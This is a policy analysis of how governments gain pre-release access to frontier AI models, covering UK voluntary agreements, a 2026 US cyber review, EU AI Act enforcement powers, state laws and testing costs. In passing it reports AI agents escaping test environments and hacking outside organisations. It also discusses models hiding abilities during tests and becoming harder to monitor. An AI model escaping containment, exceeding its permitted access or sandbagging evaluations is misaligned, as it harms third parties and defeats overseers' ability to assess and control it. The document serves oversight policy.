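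The last failure is the hardest to prevent. A government cannot sue a developer for ignoring a non-binding memorandum, so it would need another penalty, such as reserving public contracts for companies that submit their models for testing. Britain gave up this option with Google DeepMind. Under their memorandum, taking part neither helps nor harms the company when it competes for government work. The clause is reasonable, since a department buying software should choose the best offer, but it means the company can stop cooperating without losing any government sales.

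Publicity is the other obvious penalty, but a testing body has little to gain from complaining publicly about one model if it wants to stay on good terms with the company and expects to ask for its next one. After the Mythos 5.1 report, a British government spokesperson said that UK AISI continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

### The case for voluntary agreements

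Despite these weaknesses, agreements have produced access faster than legislation usually could. UK AISI began work in November 2023 and was testing unreleased models within about three months. The American institute published its first joint results less than three months after announcing its agreement with Anthropic. The parties can also revise an agreement when the technology changes, and NIST said it drafted the 2026 agreements to allow this.

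The better argument for voluntary agreement is that it encourages candour. A law can require a developer to supply a model and a set of documents, but it is much harder to require an engineer to mention that the model does far better with different tools. A reluctant company can obey an order without volunteering anything, whereas willing companies have shared a good deal more. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from September 2025, credits OpenAI and Anthropic with giving the institute in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

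Companies have their own reasons to give government testers access. Microsoft argues that tests for national security risks need expertise that only government bodies hold, and a developer can't hire a team with access to secret intelligence about attackers. Government testers may also find a way around a safeguard before criminals do. According to eWeek, Anthropic changed its defences in response to earlier government tests. But this incentive is strongest for flaws that a company can fix cheaply. It is much weaker when a finding might delay a profitable release, which is when the public most needs the developer to be candid.

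Critics of the British approach think the Mythos 5.1 episode exposed this problem. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory, TNW reported. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, instead argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious". If he is right, even a British law might not secure access, because the US government could press American developers not to share their models abroad.

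A legal duty to provide access could coexist with voluntary help. A company could be required to hand over the model and still choose to let its engineers talk to the testers because it benefits. But its lawyers might then treat every conversation as possible evidence against it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no power to fine anyone, which probably makes engineers more willing to speak freely, and it seems keen to keep that advantage. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1, states that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

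## The United States pre-release review created in 2026

CAISI makes its agreements with one company at a time. In June 2026, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 created a voluntary review that involves several agencies. The review covers only cyber capability, which is a model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems.

### Mythos and the abandoned May draft

Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model prompted the order, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews.com. Anthropic at first refused to release Mythos to the public because the model could expose weaknesses in the systems of banks, governments and hospitals. The company later released it with restrictions on its use. Until then, the administration had mostly argued that government should not interfere while American companies competed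 with China.

The order tries to give defenders a head start in using models that find software flaws. If a hospital's software supplier can use such a model a month before criminals can, the supplier has time to fix what it finds. Besides creating the review, the order told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for flaws and decide which to fix first.

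Trump had been due to sign a stronger version on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The draft reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, while the signed order allows at most 30. In 90 days, testers could design new tests for an unfamiliar ability and repeat any that broke. But Mythos 5.1 came out about three months after the government's dispute with Anthropic over Mythos 5, so a 90-day review could last almost until a model's successor is ready. BGR calls the signed version a workable starting point but acknowledges that some people may object to its 30-day review period.

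### How a model goes through the review

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design the review. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, share the work and consult the White House and NIST.

Their first task is a classified benchmark, a set of tests that lets officials compare the hacking skills of different models. Classification makes it harder for developers to train on the questions and lets testers use secret knowledge of real attacks. It also prevents outside researchers from checking the quality of the tests.

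The officials then need a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", whatever it cost to train. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The order is somewhat unclear about whether this means setting the threshold or judging each model, but Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, interprets it as both. A model that could guide someone through growing a virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the review, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

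Suppose a company plans to give a new model to a group of banks on March 1, 2027, and to the public in April.

1. In January, while the model is still in development, the company can ask the government whether it is covered.
2. If it is, the company can give the government access from January 30, which is 30 days before the banks receive it.
3. The company and the government together choose the "trusted partners" that get early access, in this case the banks.
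4. The company releases the model to the public in April. The order does not give the government any power to stop it.

Under the order, the developer counts the 30 days back from the date it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as the period before public release. In this example, the government would see the model about two months before the public. The order does not specify when the period begins if a company skips the partner stage.

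Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offers three days is still within the terms. The full period contains about 21 working days, one more than the minimum in the EU's code of practice. The order does not specify what kind of access the government gets, so a developer could supply only the version that customers will use. The framework must include rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and how the government may use the model, which gives the developer some protection.

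The trusted partners are supposed to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that could use covered models for defence, but it sets no criteria for choosing among them. Early access to a leading model is commercially valuable, and a bank that doesn't get it may reasonably suspect favouritism. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, denies that the administration picks winners and losers. Public criteria would make that denial more credible. Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria based on the function an organisation performs.

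### Whether the NSA should set and apply the standard

The NSA is a natural choice for the technical work because of its knowledge of hacking, and it can test a model against methods that a civilian agency may never see. But it gathers foreign intelligence partly by exploiting weaknesses in other countries' systems. A model that finds such weaknesses is useful to the agency as well as dangerous, so the limits on how the government may use the model are very important.

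The NSA reportedly wants access to all models. The practical argument for this is that the agency cannot tell whether a model reaches the threshold until someone has tested it. The order leaves it to the developer to ask whether a model is covered, and one that never asks could release a model that would have been. Access to all models would close that gap, but it would also send many harmless models through an intelligence agency, which could make developers less willing to take part.

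Liu objects to one agency both setting and applying the standard. For example, the benchmark might have 100 hacking tasks and a threshold of 60. If a new model completed 55, the NSA's director would decide that it was not covered. But the testers might have given the model poor tools, when a competent attacker would have got it to 70, or the threshold might have been too high to begin with. Either way, the agency would have to find fault with its own work, and outsiders could not see the tasks, the tools or the score.

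The simplest form of the objection overlooks how many agencies are involved. Several departments develop the benchmark, and the NSA's director has to consult officials elsewhere in government. The order also lets the government share its assessments with developers, who may spot a badly run test. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the Commerce Department manages the reviews in practice, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already put top models through them.

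These arrangements don't address Liu's main point. The director must consult other officials, but they all work for the same president, and the order doesn't let them overrule the director. A developer can challenge a score, but it will have more reason to do so when the score brings its model into the review than when the score leaves it out. Moving the daily work to Commerce helps little if the NSA still sets the threshold.

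Liu proposes that federally funded research centres assess the work independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. The centres' staff could examine the benchmark without publishing it. Liu accepts that this would take extra time and money, but considers this manageable. A sensible compromise would be for the centres to check the benchmark and threshold in advance and a sample of results afterwards, so that they don't take time from the review, which lasts at most 30 days.

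### The unpublished framework

The officials met their August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that the White House would discuss the framework with industry the next day. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it.

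After the meeting, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models. This would spare small developers a process designed for large companies, but the government could then examine these models only after their weights are public, when its findings can no longer keep a dangerous model from spreading. An exemption based on price and openness is also somewhat inconsistent with an order that defines covered models by what they can do.

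Some objections concerned who had seen the document. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish it, and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. A company that has read the rules can plan its launch around them and reserve engineers for the government's questions, while a smaller competitor that hasn't must guess whether its next model will be covered.

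The administration has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, but that reason does not apply to the whole framework. Without revealing any test questions, it could publish the timetable, the kind of access it expects, the rules for choosing partners and the way a developer can contest a decision.

The secrecy has also led to a freedom-of-information dispute. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, but agencies may withhold properly classified material and companies' confidential business information. Those exemptions could plausibly cover the benchmark and what developers disclose about their models, but they apply less clearly to ordinary procedural rules.

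The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when the legal publication Lawfare ran *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The article's unanswered questions about the review included which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

### Testing in the United States first

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico first reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies", and that the aim was to secure US systems before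 partners received the models.

This makes some sense, because each additional organisation with an unreleased model is another place from which it could leak, and American agencies may want to fix their own systems first. But the second tester may get no time at all. If the US agencies take 30 days and the company launches on day 31, UK AISI misses its chance to test the model before release, even though no one refused it access. American users could lose out too, because a British team might find a flaw that the American one missed.

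Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request. When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, the model it had withheld from UK AISI, it said it was working with the US government to expand access to international partners. This makes it more likely that Washington influenced the decision to withhold the model, although Anthropic declined to comment. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described the September news as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Stan names only Mythos 5.1, so Kelly may have counted the same model twice.

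After the administration dropped the request in October, American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against its wishes, The Straits Times reported, but they were not obliged to. OpenAI shared GPT-6 Astra around that time. It is unclear whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1, or whether its access to later models has returned to what it was before September.

### Whether the review amounts to licensing

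The White House's fact sheet states that the order does not create a licensing system, in which a company would need the government's permission before selling a product. The order itself states that its review provisions must not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Conner nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system.

The clause prevents officials from using this part of the order as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws, which another provision expressly preserves. A third provision states that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue if the government broke its promise to keep the review voluntary.

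The administration used its other powers within weeks. In June, after a reported jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards), the Commerce Department banned foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* reported that the ban forced Anthropic to take both models offline for more than two weeks. The same month, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026) in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from both developers.

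Approving customers one at a time is very close to licensing, whatever the administration calls it. But all three events happened before officials finished the framework, so they are better evidence of how the administration treats leading developers than of how the review works. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, OpenAI had also agreed to take part within days of the order. That was before the intervention over GPT-5.6, and a company may well want the government's help in finding flaws.

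The charge that the review amounts to licensing in practice is therefore largely fair for Anthropic and OpenAI, which have good reason to think that refusing a review could prevent a launch. It is much weaker for developers of cheap open models, which the framework reportedly exempts. For the large companies, the present arrangement may even be worse than a licence in one respect, because under informal pressure they may not know what would satisfy the officials, whereas a well-designed licensing law has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers similarly criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

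### The September accord and the task force

On September 29, the heads of six companies joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord describes four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any attempt to break into other systems.
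- A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

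The accord cannot replace a government examination. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work, and could approve them without learning how much of a cyberattack the model can carry out. The company also hires the auditor. Curi reported that officials still expect outside audits and reports to boards to have serious consequences under securities law, which punishes companies that mislead investors. This could give directors a strong reason to take a bad audit seriously, but only if the auditor examines the right things and the company tells investors something that later proves false.

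In early October, the administration gave a new task force 120 days to recommend what the government should do about AI. Its members disagree about the review. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have privately pushed for some oversight, according to Curi, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that it could slow development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, one of the task force's chairs, argued that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete and suggested that different agencies might end up regulating different uses of AI.

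The task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. A week later it asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That report could give the administration grounds to extend the pre-release review beyond hacking. If the 120 days began when the task force adopted its charter on October 15, they will end in mid-February 2027.

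The accord got its first deadlines on December 3, when the task force's chairs met representatives of the companies. The signatories are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December and also accepted deadlines for setting up internal controls, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The accord remains nonbinding, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

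## Laws that compel developers to give access

Under the EU AI Act, unlike the White House accord, a developer that refuses a government tester access to its model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The United States and Britain have no equivalent power, although US senators have proposed one. China makes developers submit public chatbots for checks before launch, but mainly to control the chatbots' output.

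### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. These companies must keep technical documents on their models and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm, its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, and today's frontier models are well above that threshold.

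The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. *Article 91*, in the official text on the Commission's website, lets it request the documents that a developer must keep and any other information needed to judge the developer's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for a misleading answer. A panel of independent scientists can also ask the Commission to send a request if a third of the panel's members support it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

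*Article 92* covers access to the model itself. The AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It can evaluate any general-purpose model if the information it has gathered is insufficient to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In that case it does not have to request information first, which could save weeks in an emergency. The Commission may ask for access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

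Under *Article 93*, the Commission can tell a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require risk reduction only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a recall only has to be necessary and appropriate. A developer can also offer its own remedies, which the Commission can make binding.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in turnover could pay up to €600 million, and a start-up with €100 million up to €15 million. Refusing access to a model is an offence even if the model turns out to be harmless. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and hear its side before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

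### What counts as access

Article 92 left much open to dispute, because a developer could claim that an ordinary customer account was access through an interface. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) settles most of this. Access can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model, the ability to inspect and change the system while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The regulation does not mention versions with reduced safeguards, but the Commission can presumably ask for one if the developer's employees can use it.

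The Commission can also specify how fast the model must respond and how many requests it must handle, so a developer cannot comply by providing a connection too slow for serious testing. It can order the developer to stop recording what the testers send. UK AISI has to negotiate for these terms.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages.

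### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that the powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The implementing regulation followed on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 or later, but did not delay enforcement against general-purpose models. For models on the market before August 2025, the powers apply only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This later date has little effect on frontier testing because developers have replaced most of those models.

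Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says the office sent them on September 1 to more than 30 recipients. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

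The AI Office then looked into two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Euronews). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether they affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

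The Commission has publicly threatened to go much further. On September 11 its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). Bloomberg reported in December that formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). By early December 2026 it had not announced using Article 92 to obtain a model, so nobody knows how a developer would respond.

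### Models that are not yet on the market

The EU's power may be weakest before release, when testing is most useful. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Both summer incidents happened during testing, and according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, though lawyers have questioned that reading.

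Some arguments support the Commission's position. Developers must notify it when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's help pages, so the Act clearly places some duties on them before launch. The emergency power to keep a model off the market would also be of little use if the Commission had to wait for the launch. But these arguments support a right to block a release better than they support a right to test an unreleased model. Until a court rules, a government that copies the EU's law should explicitly include pre-release access in its own version.

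A developer can also choose not to offer a model in Europe. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that when Anthropic was restricting access to its Mythos model, it offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency. If a model isn't sold in the EU, the EU probably has to rely on such offers, as Britain does.

### A request for weights

Suppose a US developer with €20 billion in turnover sells a model in Europe. In March 2027, the AI Office suspects that the model hides some of its hacking ability during tests. The office requests the developer's internal results, but they don't settle the matter. After consulting the Board, the Commission orders the company to deliver a copy of the weights within 20 business days.

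The company's lawyers would probably first object that handing over the weights would expose trade secrets, since anyone holding the weights could run the company's main product. The Act's confidentiality rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78* reproduces, require everyone involved in enforcement to protect trade secrets, including source code. These rules govern how the Commission handles the weights, but they don't entitle the company to withhold them. Even so, Oxford Law Blogs (2025) considers trade secrecy claims a real challenge for enforcement. The company might also doubt that a legal promise of confidentiality would help much after a leak.

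The company would have a better argument in proportionality, the EU principle that an authority may demand no more than its purpose requires. For high-risk AI systems, Article 74 gives regulators the source code only if they need it to judge compliance and other audit methods have failed or proved insufficient. The company could argue that weights deserve at least as much protection. The Commission could reply that lawmakers included that condition in Article 74 but left it out of Article 92. But the implementing regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the company offers fine-tuning on its own servers, with logging switched off, the Commission would struggle to explain why it needs a copy of the weights. The sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning is also the method most likely to reveal the hidden ability.

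The lawyers might also argue that the Commission could not add weights through an implementing regulation, because Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. This argument seems weaker, because the article's phrase "further appropriate technical means and tools" is broad, but no court has yet ruled on it.

Export control could be the hardest objection to answer. If the US Commerce Department banned foreign access to the model, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not obey both governments, and the Commission cannot overrule American law. Testing the model on the company's American servers might not solve the problem, because European officials would still gain access. To fine the company, the Commission would have to show that the refusal was intentional or negligent, which would be difficult. It could still restrict the model's sale in Europe under Article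 93, which does not require fault. If the weights are already in European data centres that serve European customers, the company would have to explain why the Commission's testers are a greater danger than those customers.

The developer would ask where the Commission planned to store the model file securely. If the Commission has no convincing answer, it should test the model on the developer's machines, which the regulation allows.

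The most likely result is therefore supervised access on the company's own servers. The company could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime unless a judge suspended it. It could also withdraw the model from Europe, which would protect Europeans from the product, but the Commission would not learn whether its suspicion was right.

### Federal law in the United States

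Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would go further than the EU's law. The Energy Department would run an evaluation programme for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers would have to take part and, on request, supply the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

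The bill would give the power to a department that already has classified laboratories and large computers, so developers would have less reason to object on security grounds. Tying access to deployment also solves the EU's problem with unreleased models. The compute threshold is less convincing, since the programme would not cover a smaller model with unusual hacking skill. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced another bill, which would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills.

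President Biden's October 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to make developers report on their models. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests, but they did not have to hand over the model. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A president can immediately end a duty that rests on an executive order, and most of the 1950 act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

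In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

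An FTC demand can cover electronic files, so it could arguably include a model's weights. But the agency would have to connect the request to a possible offence, such as advertising a safeguard that doesn't work, and ask a court to enforce the demand if the company refused. The power is therefore useful for finding out whether a company misled its customers, but a poor basis for routinely testing whether new models could help someone build a weapon.

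### State laws on frontier models

Three states have passed laws aimed specifically at large frontier developers. The details of New York's law come from *New York RAISE Act*, an article in The Paypers, and those of Illinois's law come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |
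| **New York, RAISE Act** | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| **Illinois, SB 315** | Start of 2027 | Meet similar duties, and undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 |

None of these laws appears to give the state a right to test the model. Illinois comes closest, because an outside auditor will examine the developer. But the state will receive the auditor's conclusions and cannot run its own tests to check them. A state attorney general who sued a company over a false report could ask the court for access to the model as evidence, but that would come long after release.

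The laws can still help testers. California's incident reports may show them which failures to look for, and a published framework commits a company to claims that others can check. However, a company that never tested its model for hidden abilities would have nothing to report about them.

### Britain and China

The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but Britain still has no law that lets UK AISI demand access to a model. Other British regulators have limited powers for their own purposes. For example, the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can inspect how a company processes personal data, but could hardly use that power to measure how well a model can hack.

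China checks many models before launch. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means most public chatbots. The developer assesses its own service and files the results with the internet regulator, which can test the service before accepting the filing. Officials can also require the developer to provide technical help and explain its training data and algorithms.

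Under a 2024 technical standard for the assessment, the developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, many of them about political content, discrimination and privacy. Human reviewers check the answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. In another test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. A model could pass both tests and still be very good at designing a cyberattack. The measures also exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so they don't give the state routine access to a developer's most advanced internal systems.

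China's system shows that a government can require checks on hundreds of products before release if it uses a standard test and leaves most of the work to the developer. Because it relies on the developer in this way, the system offers little protection against one that presents its results selectively.

### Whether compulsion is worth having

The main argument for compelling access is that a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement just when a government most needs to see its model, as UK AISI found with Mythos 5.1. A law also treats developers alike, so a company that cooperates doesn't lose time to a competitor that refuses. The EU's experience in October gives some support to this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, and the AI Office could demand more when those were insufficient.

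Legal powers can also work without a formal order. A developer that knows the Commission could demand employee-level access has a reason to offer reasonable access first. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes a similar effect under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission's first cases brought no fines in their first year, but platforms took compliance more seriously once they saw it ask questions and publish preliminary findings.

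Critics of compulsion worry that companies will launch elsewhere and that engineers will be less candid with testers. A government could protect candour by separating the people who test models from those who decide on fines, but in the EU the Commission does both. Scott Kupor's objection that fixed laws quickly become obsolete applies less to the EU's law, because the 2024 Act set out a broad power and the Commission filled in the details two years later.

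The power to compel access may be of little use to a government that lacks the means to test models. The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the spring of 2026, just over 40 of them in its safety unit, whereas UK AISI has over 100 technical staff. Britain has examined many leading models before release, while the Commission has yet to announce an evaluation under Article 92. The comparison is a little unfair because the Commission has had its powers for only four months, but it suggests that, at least at first, a government learns more from good testers and willing companies than from legal powers alone.

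A shortage of compute is easier to work around than a shortage of people. The Commission can require a developer to serve the model fast enough for the tests, so that much of the computing happens on the developer's own machines, but it cannot require the developer to supply independent testers. It can appoint outside experts, but the implementing regulation requires it to consider any contracts they have had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. This safeguard is sensible, but it counts against many of the people who know frontier models best. Christoph describes the pool of qualified evaluators as even thinner than the office's own staff.

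Without enough testers, a regulator may not know what to ask for. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament argued in an open letter, described by Uuk, that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results.

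A legal power to compel access is worth having before a government has the capacity to test models, because parliaments take years to pass a law and a small team can use information requests from the first day. But the government should hire testers when it passes the law. Without them its requests may be vague, and a developer can comply fully with a vague request while revealing very little.

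## Estimating the compute and staff for an examination

A government can work out most of an examination's cost before it receives the model. Four formulas cover the machines and the cost of running the tests:

- Memory for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter
- Operations to run the model = 2 × active parameters × tokens
- Operations to fine-tune the model = 6 × active parameters × tokens
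- Price of a set of tests = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token

A government that runs the model on its own machines needs all four. With black-box access, the developer supplies the machines, so the government mainly needs to know the price per token. Neither estimate includes the salaries of the people who write the tests and interpret the results, which are often the largest cost.

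### Fitting a model into memory

Chips can run a model quickly only if they hold its weights in their own fast memory. Developers commonly store each weight, or parameter, in one or two bytes. Using fewer bytes saves memory but can make the model slightly less accurate.

A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each needs 1,000 GB of memory. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB, and a standard server contains eight of these chips, or 1,128 GB, so the model fits with only 128 GB to spare.

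The chips need that spare memory to store intermediate results for every token the model has read during a task. If these results take up 100 kilobytes per token, a long task with a million tokens of history fills 100 GB, and the server can run only one such task at a time. Adding a second server raises the spare memory to 1,256 GB, enough for 12 long tasks at once, so doubling the hardware far more than doubles the amount of testing.

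### Running and fine-tuning a model

Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count towards the total. A trillion-parameter model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token, although the chips still have to hold all the parameters.

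Fine-tuning takes about six operations per active parameter per token, because the computer must also work out how to adjust the weights. Training the same model on 1 billion tokens takes 6 × 100 billion × 1 billion, or 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40% of the H200's theoretical maximum, would need about 420 hours. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) assumes a price of $2.50 an hour for the H100, an older chip that calculates as fast but has less memory. At that price, the job would cost about $1,050.

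This figure is misleadingly low, because conventional training needs around 16 bytes of memory per parameter. A trillion-parameter model would need 16,000 GB, or 15 servers with 120 chips in total. The servers could finish the calculations in about three and a half hours, but the government would need access to all of them at once. Less demanding methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra ones, which takes only a few servers. Testers may also need far less data. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training on a single correct answer was enough to restore the hidden abilities.

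Studying a model's internal activity requires storage as well as chips. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each of which produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token. Saving all of them takes almost a megabyte per token, so 10 million tokens would fill about 10 terabytes. Researchers usually save a few layers or a sample of the text instead. Training a probe on this data takes little computing power, but an engineer must first modify the software that runs the model so that it records the layers' outputs.

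### The price of a set of tests

Suppose a government has 200 hacking tasks and wants the model to attempt each one ten times, with 5 million tokens per attempt. The tests use 10 billion tokens in total. At an average price of $5 per million tokens, they cost $50,000.

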